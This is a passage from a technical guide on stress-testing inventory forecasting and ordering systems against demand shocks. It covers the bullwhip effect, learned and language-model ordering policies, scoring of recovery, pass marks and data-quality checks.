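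| | Customers wait | Customers leave, shop records only sales | Customers leave, shop estimates true demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in the record | 500 | 129 | 500 |
| Inventory position | −171 | 200 | 200 |
| Four-week average | 200 | 107 | 200 |
| Order-up-to level | 629 | 351 | 629 |
| Order | 800 | 151 | 429 |
| Right order if demand returns to 100 | 500 | 129 | 129 |
| Right order if demand stays at 500 | 1,700 | 1,329 | 1,329 |

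If the surge is over, the order for 800 is 300 units too large. The order for 151 is only 22 too large, because the forecast used censored demand, which left out most of the surge. A tester who tried only one-week surges might conclude that ignoring lost customers does no harm.

The harm appears when demand stays at 500 units a week. The shop then sells 129, 100, 100, 151, 100, 100 and 189 units in the first seven weeks, about a quarter of the 3,500 that customers want. It cannot sell more than its supplier delivers, and it bases its orders on past sales, so recorded demand rises very slowly. The tester should therefore run both a short and a lasting surge, and repeat each with customers who wait for stock and customers who leave.

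### The bullwhip effect

The 800 units follow from a simple rule. Last Monday's order brought the inventory position up to the old level, and the week's demand then reduced it. This Monday's order has to replace that demand and also cover any change in the level:

order = demand + (new level − old level).

For the surge, this gives 500 + (629 − 329) = 800. When customers leave, sales replace demand, which gives 129 + 22 = 151.

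A four-week average adds a quarter of any surprise to the forecast, and the shop has to cover three weeks of demand. The level therefore rises by three quarters of the surprise, and the shop orders 1.75 extra units for each extra unit of demand. If the lead time were four weeks, the shop would have to cover five weeks and would order 1,000 units after the same surge. With three weeks to cover, a 52-week average would reduce the order to 523, but it would take a year to adapt fully if demand had really changed.

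The surge also distorts later orders. It stays in the average for four weeks, during which the shop orders 800, 100, 100 and 100 units. When it drops out, the level falls by 300 and the shop orders nothing for three weeks, even though customers still ask for 100 units a week. A supplier could mistake this gap for a collapse in demand, and a test that stops after the first large order will miss it.

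If a wholesaler uses the same rule and the same three-week cover, it will respond to the shop's order for 800 by ordering 1,325 from the manufacturer. A manufacturer that plans production the same way would schedule 2,244 units. This tendency for swings in orders to grow at each stage of a supply chain is called the bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) traces the classic demonstration, the Beer Game, to work by Forrester in 1961 and Sterman in 1989. Players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and try to meet demand at the lowest total cost. A small, temporary change in customer demand causes large swings in orders further up the chain.

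One cause is that a supplier sees only its customer's orders, so the wholesaler can't tell that 300 of the 800 units come from a revised forecast. In an experiment by Croson and Donohue, summarised in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock levels along the chain reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The effect also occurs in quiet weeks. With independent weekly demand and a four-week average, each order equals 1.75 times the latest week's demand minus 0.75 times the demand of four weeks earlier. The variance of orders is 1.75² + 0.75² ≈ 3.6 times the variance of demand, provided orders never reach zero. Their standard deviation is 38, compared with 20 for demand. Testers need this baseline because an order of 170 is unremarkable under such a policy even without a shock.

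### How learned policies choose an order

A network that outputs an order directly has no visible level, so the tester cannot use this rule to predict its response. The order depends on how the developers trained the network and which situations the training covered.

In reinforcement learning, a program places orders in a simulated shop and adjusts its ordering policy based on the resulting costs. Xie and colleagues compare two versions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) places somewhat random orders and makes the successful ones more likely, but limits how much the policy can change at each step. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a second network to predict the future cost of any order in any situation, then adjusts the policy towards orders with a lower predicted cost.

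The alternative is to differentiate through the simulator. Because the arithmetic of stock is known, a program can calculate how changing each order would change the total cost. If the example item ends a week ten units short, one more unit would have saved 4, and if it ends with ten units left over, one more would have cost 1. The program adds up these effects over all products and weeks, including effects on later weeks, and uses the total to adjust the network. If each order affected only its own week, the adjustments would cancel out when one week in five ended short, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. This matches the newsvendor quantile but does not require a separate forecast.

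Madeka and colleagues call their version of this method DirectBackprop. Alvo and colleagues, who had begun running experiments before they learned of the Amazon work, call theirs hindsight differentiable policy optimisation.

With either approach, the network learns only from situations that occur in the simulation. When demand for the example item is normal and the level is 329, the position on a Monday is between 189 and 269 about 95% of the time. Training on such weeks doesn't teach the network what to order when the position is −171 or 1,000.

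*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* maps the orders a policy places at different stock levels. In a test with steady demand, the stock levels that occurred formed a small cluster on the map. Outside the cluster, the policy sometimes ordered more when it had more stock, which the best policy never does. Maps for a five-week lead time showed more of these errors. Those maps varied only two of the stock figures and set the rest to zero, so they probably showed combinations that would not occur in steady conditions.

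An unfamiliar lead time causes a similar problem. Alibaba's network receives each product's lead time as an input, but that lead time is usually five or seven days, so the training data include few cases like a supplier who suddenly needs a month. A network trained only on products with a two-week lead time could learn to ignore that input altogether. For the example item, doubling the lead time raises the right level to 538, so the right order at a position of 229 is 309 units, but a network that ignores lead time would still order 100.

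Amazon's network has some protection against an unfamiliar level of demand. The software divides the inputs by average recent demand and multiplies the network's output by the same number. If sales rise from 100 to 500 and settle there, the inputs look much as they did before the rise, and the order is five times larger.

The protection is weaker while demand is changing. Suppose the software averages four weeks and estimates the surge week correctly at 500, so the scaling factor doubles to 200. If customers left, the inventory position is 200. The network then receives a position of 1.0 instead of the usual 2.3, and the latest week's demand as 2.5 instead of 1. It may never have been trained on this combination, and the software multiplies its output by twice the usual factor. A collapse in demand has the opposite effect. If average demand falls to 20 while the position is still 229, the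 network receives a position of 11.5.

### What the published tests contained

Four papers provide most of the public evidence on learned ordering policies at this scale. Only one tested its policies on an identified demand shock.

| Work | Data | Main comparison | Demand shock in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madeka and colleagues | 80,000 Amazon products, 2017–2019, and a live trial | Newsvendor rules and perfect foresight | None reported |
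| Alvo and colleagues | Problems with known solutions, and 32,768 sales series from the grocer Favorita | Best possible policy, and newsvendor rules | No, earthquake period removed |
| *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* | Simulated demand, and about 33,000 Favorita series | Standard ordering rules, and the same network with a penalty | Yes, the 2016 earthquake |
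| Xie and colleagues | Simulated demand, Alibaba sales data and live use | Alibaba's earlier systems, and the same methods without added structure | None reported |

Madeka and colleagues scored each policy as a percentage of what a policy with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned. When the test began with stock left by a newsvendor rule, DirectBackprop scored 79.3% and the newsvendor rule scored 65.5%. When it began with no stock, DirectBackprop scored 58.4% and the newsvendor rule 29.3%. Starting with no stock resembles the situation after a run on every product at once, so this is a useful test of recovery. But demand in the test was ordinary, and the simulated suppliers always shipped the full order, which real suppliers might not do after such a run.

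Alvo and colleagues first tested their policies on problems for which researchers can calculate or closely bound the lowest possible cost. The policies came within 0.35% of that cost on average in all four groups of problems, which is strong evidence that the training method works when conditions stay the same. On the Favorita data, the policies also beat several newsvendor rules that used a neural forecast.

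For that second test, Alvo and colleagues removed all data from mid-April 2016 onwards because of a major earthquake in Ecuador. They also dropped every series with no sales in at least a tenth of its weeks, since the zeros might be stockouts. Both choices make the data a better measure of normal demand, but they remove the records that would be most useful for a shock test. Alvo and colleagues consider the remaining data a good stress test because demand varies so much over the year. That variation includes Christmas, but the network received the number of days until Christmas as an input, so it had a warning it would not have before a shock.

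Alibaba's live results also come from ordinary trading. In July 2024, it tried its new policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the rest, the stockout rate fell by 0.83% and average stock by 9.5 days of sales. The company had chosen products with serious inventory problems, and some would probably have improved anyway. After a much wider launch in April 2025, Xie and colleagues estimated a smaller reduction in average stock, of one day of sales for imported products and two for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. They mention that an earlier Alibaba system dealt with suppliers who delivered only part of an order during COVID-19, but their tests do not include such shortages.

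### A test that included an earthquake

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* kept the period that Alvo's team removed. It trained policies on the first 42 weeks of 2013, which contained no Christmas, without giving them the date. It then ran them on 30,000 Favorita series for more than three years from January 2014, with a five-week lead time. Each Christmas was therefore a surprise, as was the surge in sales around the April 2016 earthquake.

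The researchers trained 200 policies at each of five sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000 products. They then trained matching policies with a penalty for orders that responded wrongly to stock.

Most of the policies handled the surges in demand. In one example, where the policies were trained on a large sample, both versions placed big orders soon after each surge had depleted the stock, and their orders then stabilized. But some policies trained without the penalty failed completely. One, trained on 1,000 products, kept increasing its purchases after the earthquake even as unsold stock piled up.

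The map of orders for a single product suggests why. Within the usual range of 0 to 300 units, the two versions ordered similar amounts. Beyond it, the unpenalised policy's orders were essentially "noise", and some were large despite ample stock. Suppose a network orders 100 units of the example item at a position of 229, but 300 at any position above 600. If a surge of orders lifts the position to 700, the shop will buy 300 units a week while customers take 100, so the position will grow by 200 a week and never return to the range where the network works properly.

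| Products in training | Median reward without penalty | Mean reward without penalty | Median reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | −4.37 billion | 2,134 |
| 1,000 | 2,198 | −734,987 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,240 | 2,232 | 2,240 |

The medians barely differ, so a tester who trained and tested one policy would probably have seen nothing wrong. But a few policies lost enormous amounts, which shows in the means. Testers should therefore train the same design several times, on different samples and from different random starts, and look at the worst result. A company should also repeat the shock test on the exact network it intends to use, since a good result from one training run does not guarantee a good result from the next.

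Training on more products also helped. With 10,000 products, the mean without the penalty was close to the median, which rules out losses as large as the earlier ones. A larger sample presumably contains a wider range of demand and stock levels, even if none of the products has been through an earthquake.

It is harder to tell how much the penalty raised the mean reward, because the paper's mean rewards with the penalty are identical to its median rewards without it for samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 products. This looks like a copying error. The paper's chart for 1,000 products does show fewer very poor results with the penalty.

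The same paper used the earthquake to compare a network that orders directly with a system that forecasts demand and then applies the newsvendor quantile. The network earned 0.62% more over the 85 weeks before the earthquake and 0.85% more over the full 156 weeks, which implies an advantage of about 1.2% in the last 71 weeks. This is weak evidence that direct ordering copes better with a shock, because the last 71 weeks include many ordinary ones and goods in the experiment arrived immediately rather than weeks later.

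### Does built-in structure help outside the training range?

The penalty uses known properties of the best ordering policy when sales are lost and deliveries take time. One more unit of stock should reduce the order by between zero and one unit. If the example item's position rises from 229 to 239, an order of 100 should fall to between 90 and 100. Units ordered recently should reduce the order at least as much as units already on the shelf.

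During training, the program measures how the order responds to a small change in stock. If the order rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of stock, it breaks the rule by 0.5, and the program subtracts a penalty from the reward equal to 0.5 squared (0.25) times a chosen weight. In steady conditions, the penalty lowered the average reward by at most 0.26%, even with the heaviest weight.

This protection requires few resources, but it has two gaps. The program checks the rule only at stock levels that occur in training, and the researchers acknowledge that they can only hope the policy follows it at other levels. The rule also limits only how the order responds to stock, so a policy that orders 1,000 units every week, whatever the stock, meets all of these conditions.

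A base-stock rule, also called an order-up-to rule, gives stronger protection if its target does not depend on stock. With a target of 329, the rule orders nothing at any position above 329, so the runaway loop cannot start. But this protects only against unfamiliar stock levels. If someone enters last week's sales as 4,000 instead of 100, the four-week average becomes 1,075 and the target becomes 3,254. At a position of 229, the shop would order 3,025 units.

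Alibaba's target depends on stock, so its network could still produce the loop. For example, a target of 329 at a stock position of 229 gives an order of 100, while a target of 1,300 at a position of 1,000 gives a larger order, 300, despite the higher stock.

In offline tests of Alibaba's design by Xie and colleagues, the best policy combined the base-stock form with a second constraint, which builds the target from recent and forecast demand. With DDPG, using the base-stock form alone left the stockout rate 6.0 percentage points higher than the combination, and stock lasted 6.5 days longer. Using the demand constraint alone left the stockout rate 4.4 points higher than the combination, with slightly less stock. These results suggest that the base-stock form is not the most important part of the design. For policies trained by differentiating through the simulator, adding both constraints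 lowered the stockout rate by only 0.2 points and increased stock by 1.5 days. The constraints therefore seem to help most when the training method is unreliable without them.

Alvo and colleagues found a large benefit from another kind of structure. A warehouse supplying 50 stores can use one large network for everything, or a small network that all the stores share. With only 16 training examples, the large network's orders cost over 22% more than the best result for that number of stores, while the shared network's orders cost within 5% of it. The large network could learn accidental patterns, such as ordering more for one store whenever another had plenty of stock. But the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so this is evidence about scarce data rather than unfamiliar conditions.

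There are good reasons to build structure into the ordering policy, and the earthquake test suggests that it prevents some of the worst failures. However, that evidence is from one retailer in one disaster and concerns stock levels outside the training range. None of the four papers shows that structure makes a policy respond correctly to demand levels or lead times absent from its training data.

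A tester can check all three without simulating a whole shock. The tester changes one input far beyond its usual range, holds everything else constant, and reads off the order. The table gives reference orders for the example item under the order-up-to rule.

| Weekly demand | Lead time | Inventory position | Reference order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 weeks | 0 | 329 |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 229 | 100 |
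| 100 | 2 weeks | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 5,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 weeks | 229 | 309 |
| 500 | 2 weeks | 229 | 1,300 |

In the row for demand of 500, the safety stock stays at 29. A learned policy does not have to match these numbers, and ordering less may be reasonable when sales are lost. But its order should never rise as stock rises, and should fall to zero well before stock reaches 5,000. The tester should also try the same total stock in different positions, such as all on the shelf or all due next week, because a network may respond well to one and badly to the other.

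### Language-model agents that order stock

A language-model agent receives sales and stock figures as text, or looks them up with software tools, and chooses an order. It needs no training on the retailer's data. In tests so far, most documented ordering errors occurred in ordinary conditions.

In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), several language models were repeatedly given the newsvendor problem with average demand of 150. Their orders stayed close to 150, although the best order for a high-margin product with uniformly distributed demand was 225. An agent that made this error with the example item would stock up to 300 instead of 329. Even without a shock, it would run short in about half of all weeks instead of one in five.

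Long lead times make the task harder. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) compared language models with a program that calculates the order mathematically, and found that the language models fell further behind as deliveries took longer. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of tracking goods already on order. An agent that fails to count the 100 units due next week makes the same mistake as the faulty software that orders 200 on an ordinary Monday. The experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the gap may be different for newer models.

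Longer simulations test whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, an agent manages the orders, stock and prices of a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Andon Labs later extended the test to a simulated year.

More recent models still have trouble with a larger version of the task. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The machines share a warehouse, deliveries take three days, and every visit to restock a machine costs money. The study tested five models at their highest reasoning settings, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3. Four of them earned less than a conventional rule-based system. Improving a single measure often didn't raise profits because the costs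 of stock and restocking visits offset the gains. The agents also struggled to manage stock they had already committed to buy and to turn experience into better ordering rules.

The simulation includes weather, holidays and random swings in demand, but no lasting change or viral product. The random swings are large and would typically put a machine's expected daily sales between 0.3 and 2.6 times the average, but they fade quickly. As in a real shop, the agent sees only sales, not unmet demand. It could therefore make the 151-unit error from the start of this section, but Shi and colleagues' main result does not separate that error from others.

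There is less evidence from demand shocks, and some of it is encouraging. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), average demand jumped from 100 to 200 in period 16. Actual demand was 273 in that period and 170 in the next. The agent described the first figure as either an outlier or the start of a new regime, and after the second it concluded that demand had shifted. A four-period average would by then have been about 161, still below the new average of 200. The agent's conclusion was sensible, but two high periods could also be a fad, and recognising a shift does not guarantee a good order.

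In one example from the same paper, an agent may have read too much into a short run of data. Average demand fell from 116 over three periods to 79 over the next three, and the agent took this as a sign that an earlier surge was fading. By periods 20 to 24, demand was steady at about 105. If the agent had cut its stock target to match demand of 79, it would have ordered too little.

Anthropic's Project Vend tested an AI agent with real goods in 2025 by having Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others began requesting metal objects, and the agent bought a batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. The fad was very small, and the loss came from bad pricing as well as the decision to buy. This one case doesn't show how such agents generally respond to shocks.

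These agents need more test runs than a fixed rule does. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* finds that their orders can vary between runs even when demand and stock are identical, which adds to the bullwhip effect. If an agent's orders range from 80 to 120 units under the same normal conditions, a difference of 30 units between one normal run and one shock run could be chance. The tester should run each scenario many times and compare the full range of orders.

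## Scoring the tests and deciding whether a system passes

Developers usually rank forecasting models by average error, the mean size of the gap between forecast and actual demand. This ignores the direction of the error. When demand for the example item is 100, forecasts of 80 and 120 are equally inaccurate, but the first leaves the business 20 units short, which costs 80, and the second leaves it with 20 units too many, which costs 20. Zhao and colleagues add that an average doesn't show when errors happen or whether they cross a limit that matters to the business.

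*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) compared forecast error with cost in a simulation of truck spare parts. It used 48 demand scenarios, including some in which a dealer's fleet suddenly grew by 25–50%, and fed forecasts from seven methods into the same ordering rule. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, tied for the lowest average error, at 0.43 units. Croston's method, an older technique for items that sell rarely, had an error of 0.52, but ordering from XGBoost's forecasts cost 11% more. Within a scenario, error and cost were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.16. However, the method that tied with XGBoost on error cost only about 1% more than Croston's. The ordering rule also assumed normally distributed demand, which is unrealistic for rarely sold parts.

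*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found closer agreement between forecast error and cost on Walmart food sales, where the model with the lowest squared error cost less than 1% more than the cheapest model. Forecast error is therefore a reasonable way to screen models for ordinary trading, but the final decision should depend on what the orders cost.

### Measures of damage and recovery

Engineers have similar problems when they score how a transport or power network recovers from a failure. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, groups the usual measures into depth, duration, cumulative loss and speed of change. For an ordering system, the most useful measures are:

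- **Cost against the fallback policy:** the system's total cost compared with that of a simple rule the shop could use instead.
- **Cost against perfect foresight:** the extra cost compared with a policy that knows future demand but cannot change orders already sent.
- **Worst week:** the largest shortage or the highest cost in any one week.
- **Units short:** the shortage at the end of each week, added up over the test. A unit that is missing for three weeks counts as three unit-weeks.
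- **Excess stock after the shock:** the stock above its normal level, added up in the same way.
- **Time to recovery:** the number of weeks until shortages end and stock returns to normal.
- **Share of runs beyond an operating limit:** how often random versions of the same scenario exceed a limit such as the capacity of the storeroom.

*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) likewise reports stock held and units short alongside total cost. A manager can then recalculate the total if the assumed cost of a shortage turns out to be wrong.

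*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) measures the damage from a shock as the area between actual performance and the performance expected without any disruption. A tester can produce the expected performance by running the system again on the same random demand without the shock.

### The same surge under two policies

We can compare the four-week-average policy with one that always orders up to 329, using the earlier example of a one-week surge to 500 with customers who wait for stock. To keep the arithmetic simple, demand is exactly 100 in every other week.

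Both policies end each of the first three weeks 371 units short, because the first order that can respond to the surge arrives in week 4. Under the fixed policy, that order is 500 units, which clears the backlog and leaves the normal 29 units at the end of the week. Under the four-week-average policy, it is 800 units, which leaves 329. The extra stock stays at 300 units for four weeks, then falls to 200 and 100 for one week each as it sells, for a total of 1,500 unit-weeks.

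If demand instead stays at 500, customers want 1,500 units over the three weeks that the stock must cover. The fixed level of 329 therefore leaves the shop 1,171 short at the end of every week from the third onwards. With the four-week-average policy, the shop is also 1,171 short in week 3, but the shortage falls to 871, 571 and 271 over the next three weeks. By week 7 the shop has 29 units left over again.

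| Score over ten weeks | One-week surge, fixed level | One-week surge, four-week average | Lasting surge, fixed level | Lasting surge, four-week average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 4,655 | 6,155 | 42,040 | 16,220 |
| Cost above perfect foresight | 1,687 | 3,187 | 37,472 | 11,652 |
| Largest shortage in one week | 371 | 371 | 1,171 | 1,171 |
| Unit-weeks short | 1,113 | 1,113 | 10,510 | 4,026 |
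| Excess stock, unit-weeks | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| First week without a shortage | 4 | 4 | None | 7 |
| Stock back to normal | Week 4 | Week 10 | Never | Week 7 |

In the one-week case, even a policy with perfect foresight from the Monday of the surge would incur a cost of 2,968, because nothing it orders can arrive before week 3. Almost two thirds of the fixed policy's cost was therefore unavoidable.

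The worst week doesn't distinguish the policies in either case. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) makes the general point that the peak of a disturbance doesn't indicate its duration or total effect. A cumulative total doesn't show the peak or the duration, since 1,113 unit-weeks could mean 371 units short for three weeks or about 37 short for thirty. *RESMETRIC* (2025) describes measuring how long performance is below a threshold, which is useful when the people affected have chosen the threshold.

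It also helps to score the shock and the recovery separately, as *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* does. In the one-week surge, all of the difference between the policies occurs in week 4 or later, after demand has returned to normal.

A system can also stay within a limit in one run and exceed it in others. In the one-week surge, the four-week-average policy has 429 units on hand after the delivery in week 4, which would fit in a storeroom that holds 450. But if demand in the other weeks is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, the stock after that delivery has a standard deviation of about 38 and would exceed 450 in roughly 29% of runs.

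### Why the ranking depends on duration

Neither policy is better in general. The table shows how much more the four-week-average policy costs than the fixed level over 40 weeks, which is long enough for the excess stock to be sold in every case. Negative numbers mean the four-week-average policy costs less.

| Weekly demand in the surge | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
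| 200 | +300 | +245 | −280 | −1,660 | −3,770 |
| 500 | +1,500 | +2,100 | +3,245 | −2,710 | −12,020 |
| 1,000 | +4,650 | +9,800 | +27,370 | +13,790 | −7,520 |

The four-week average becomes the cheaper policy in the fourth week of a surge to 200, the sixth week of a surge to 500 and the eighth week of a surge to 1,000. The fixed level stays cheaper for longer in larger surges because the excess stock takes longer to sell. After a four-week surge to 1,000, the shop has 2,700 units too many and sells only 100 a week.

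Average forecast error would not show this pattern. If the surge lasts five weeks, a constant forecast of 100 and the four-week average have the same total absolute error on one-week-ahead forecasts, however large the surge is.

A test should therefore run each policy at increasing severities, repeat this for several durations, and show the results as curves or a grid like this one. It should express severity in units such as peak demand rather than as a statistical distance between old and new demand, because that distance failed to predict harm in the traffic tests.

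*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) found a similar change in ranking. It fitted several policies to historical data and kept them fixed as the demand pattern changed. A policy designed to withstand errors in its demand model had the lowest average cost when demand became more variable, and when the speed at which demand returned to its mean changed moderately. But when one period's demand no longer helped predict the next period's, this policy cost 2.5% more than one that assumed each period was independent. The paper concludes that managers should ask whether recent demand is still a reliable signal, as well as whether demand has changed.

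### How a good average hides a biased group

A test can also mislead if it averages over very different products. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this at the Chinese retailer JD.com in *Beyond Model Ranking*. Their dataset, RetailShiftBench, contains 31,213 product sales series of 89 days each. They varied the loss function, the measure of error that a model minimises during training. They used six loss functions in the main comparison on JD.com data and tested seven further quantile losses on Walmart's M5 data.

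Nie and colleagues measured bias as total forecast minus total sales, divided by total sales. They calculated it separately for three overlapping groups:

- **Sparse** products had no sales on at least 20% of days.
- **Skewed** products had occasional bursts that made their sales distribution lopsided, with a skewness of at least 1.
- **Volatile** products had a standard deviation at least 1.5 times their average sales.

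The table labels products in none of these groups "steady". It shows results for a simple rule based on recent sales and category trends, and for XGBoost with two loss functions.

| Forecast | Total error, % of sales | Bias, all products | Steady | Skewed | Sparse | Volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, absolute error | 42.7% | −8.8% | −3.0% | −18.5% | −38.5% | −68.5% |
| XGBoost, squared error | 46.8% | +3.5% | +2.2% | +6.1% | +11.6% | +26.2% |
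| Simple rule | 51.8% | +3.3% | +3.1% | +4.5% | +3.8% | +5.7% |

The model with the smallest total error predicted less than a third of actual sales for volatile products. This barely affects the overall figure because those products sell little. Suppose nine steady items sell 100 units a week each, and ten volatile items sell 5 each. If the forecasts for the steady items are exact and those for the volatile items are 68.5% too low, the overall bias is only −3.6%.

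Part of this bias comes from the choice of loss function. A model trained on absolute error is fitted to predict median demand, which is below average demand for products with rare bursts, as it was for the slow seller earlier. This is a fault only if the ordering policy treats the median as the average.

Another cause is that one model's forecasts are a compromise between very different products. When Nie and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model on squared error for each type of product, their measure of how much bias differs between groups fell from 0.243 to 0.041. Random groups of the same size brought no improvement, which suggests that the improvement came from grouping similar products. With absolute error, separate models raised the measure from 0.675 to 0.899, because steady products no longer masked the gap between median and mean.

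Despite its name, RetailShiftBench covers standing features of demand rather than sudden shocks, because Nie and colleagues deliberately used series with a stable weekly pattern and no breaks in trend. A shock test can still use their method of reporting bias by group, but it should assign products to groups using data from before the shock. Otherwise the shock can move a product into a different group. For example, eleven weeks at 100 and one at 500 have a skewness of about 3, which would put the normally steady example item in the skewed group.

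### Setting the pass mark before the test

The tester should write down what counts as a pass before running any scenario, because afterwards it is too easy to find a limit that the preferred system meets. Bishi and colleagues registered the target for their traffic adapter in advance, so it was clear that the adapter had failed.

Pass marks should come from what the business can bear, such as the space in the storeroom, the money it can tie up in stock and the length of a shortage that would drive customers away. For the example item, a manager might require that:

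- in normal weeks, the system costs no more than 5% above the fallback policy
- in every shock scenario, it costs no more than 25% above the fallback policy
- four weeks after demand returns to normal, it holds no more than 200 excess units
- fewer than 1 run in 100 exceeds the storeroom's capacity.

If the fixed level is the fallback, the four-week-average policy fails the shock requirement, since it costs 32% more in the one-week surge. It also fails in normal weeks, because its forecast follows random changes in demand, which raises the average cost from about 48 to about 66 a week. A shop that wants an adaptable system may have to accept some extra cost in quiet periods, and should decide in advance how much.

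In this example the extra cost is about 900 a year. If demand surges to 500 and stays there, the saving over ten weeks is 25,820, enough to cover the extra cost for almost 29 years. This overstates the benefit, because a buyer would probably raise the fixed level by hand well before week 10.

A fallback policy can also be a weak standard. In the lasting surge, a system could cost twice as much as the four-week average and still cost less than the fixed level. Pass marks should therefore include absolute limits on shortages and excess stock, as well as comparisons with the fallback.

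### Weighing scenarios without known probabilities

Nobody knows how likely the next surge is to last four weeks or eight, so the tester can't weight the results by probability and has to combine them another way. The method chosen can determine which system scores best, as it does for a surge to 1,000 units a week.

| Policy | Cost if it lasts 4 weeks | Cost if it lasts 8 weeks | Worst cost | Largest regret |
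|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 43,490 | 86,110 | 86,110 | 7,520 |
| Four-week average | 70,860 | 78,590 | 78,590 | 27,370 |

A worst-case rule picks the policy whose highest cost is lowest, which is the four-week average. This makes sense if a cost above 80,000 would close the shop. But the choice depends entirely on the harshest scenario in the test, regardless of how the policies do in the others.

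Regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best available policy in the same scenario. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret favours the fixed level, which is never more than 7,520 worse than the alternative. This rule avoids giving too much influence to a scenario that is expensive for every policy. However, regret depends on which policies are compared, so adding a third could reverse the choice between the first two.

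Managers can also assign weights by judgement. Here the four-week average has the lower expected cost only if they give the eight-week surge a weight above 78%. This break-even figure is often more useful than an exact weight, because people can usually say whether they think an eight-week surge is that much more likely. If their estimates fall on both sides of 78%, the test is inconclusive.

A plain average gives every scenario equal weight, so the mix of scenarios can determine which system scores higher. In *gym-invmgmt*, a policy trained to imitate an expert earned 95% of the perfect-foresight profit under steady demand but 33% when demand changed. A reinforcement-learning policy earned 74% and 77%, respectively. The imitator would have the higher average across these two groups if more than about two thirds of the scenarios had steady demand. *gym-invmgmt* cautions that its scenarios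 are not a representative sample of supply chains.

### Why thousands of products can amount to one shock

Products that go through the same pandemic are not independent evidence. If the results for any two products have a correlation of ρ, then n products provide about as much information about the average result as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 products and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only about 10. For features that are the same for every product, such as the length of the lockdown, the test contains a single observation.

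Narrow error bars can hide this problem. On M5, Nie and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.391 to 0.427 for the differences in bias between groups under absolute error. They obtained it by repeatedly resampling products, all forecast from the same day for the following week. The interval shows how much the result might change with other products in that week, but not with another week.

Simulating one lockdown scenario 10,000 times with different random demand gives a precise average for that scenario only. The number of runs matters less than how widely the scenarios vary in duration, cause and supply problems.

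Passing every test proves little when the tests cover only a few independent shocks. If a system passes all n of them, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 95% after one shock, 63% after three, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. Products that went viral in different months and for different reasons are closer to independent events than products caught in the same lockdown, so a retailer can learn more about demand surges from forty of them than from 10,000 products in one lockdown. It would still learn little about a shock that affects every supplier at once.

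### What the test report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see which assumptions affected the result. The report should include:

- the exact version of the forecasting model and ordering policy, with the date of the newest training data
- the size, onset, duration and aftermath of every scenario, and whether developers saw it before the test
- the starting stock, outstanding orders, lead times and costs, and what customers do when the item is out of stock
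- the information each policy received
- the pass marks and scenario weights, with the date on which someone recorded them
- results by severity, duration and product group, including failed runs and the weeks after the shock
- the number of random demand runs, training runs and independent shocks, as three separate figures.

The information a policy receives can affect its results as much as its design does. In *gym-invmgmt*, one planning method's profit rose from 66% to 95% of the perfect-foresight profit when the method was given the future path of average demand.

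The number of training runs also needs its own entry. *gym-invmgmt* tested each policy on ten random demand runs per scenario, but trained many learned policies only once for each supply-chain layout. Its results for those policies therefore describe only the particular versions that were trained.

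## Detecting when inputs or forecasts can no longer be trusted

A system that has passed its tests can still face a shock that none of them covered, so it also needs live checks before each Monday's order. The checks should start with the data, because a fault in last week's sales record affects every later calculation. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, warn that input errors can cancel any gains in a model's speed and accuracy.

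### Data faults that look like shocks

Suppose customers bought 100 units of the example item last week. The table shows how common faults would change the record.

| Fault | Recorded sales | What it resembles | Evidence of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software loads the sales file twice | 200 | A surge | Every receipt number appears twice |
| Two days' files never arrive | 71 | A moderate fall in demand | Five daily files instead of seven |
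| A shop starts reporting cases of 12 instead of units | 8 | A lockdown | The shelf lost 100 units |
| The feed fails and the software enters a zero | 0 | A closed shop or an empty shelf | No file arrived, and the shop was open with stock |
| Someone types an extra zero | 1,000 | A viral product | The shop had only 129 units to sell |

Amazon's Deequ, which Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, runs checks of this kind automatically. The user sets rules for the data, such as that a column must have no missing values, duplicates or negative numbers, or that the values in one column must always be lower than those in another. Each failed check produces a warning or an error.

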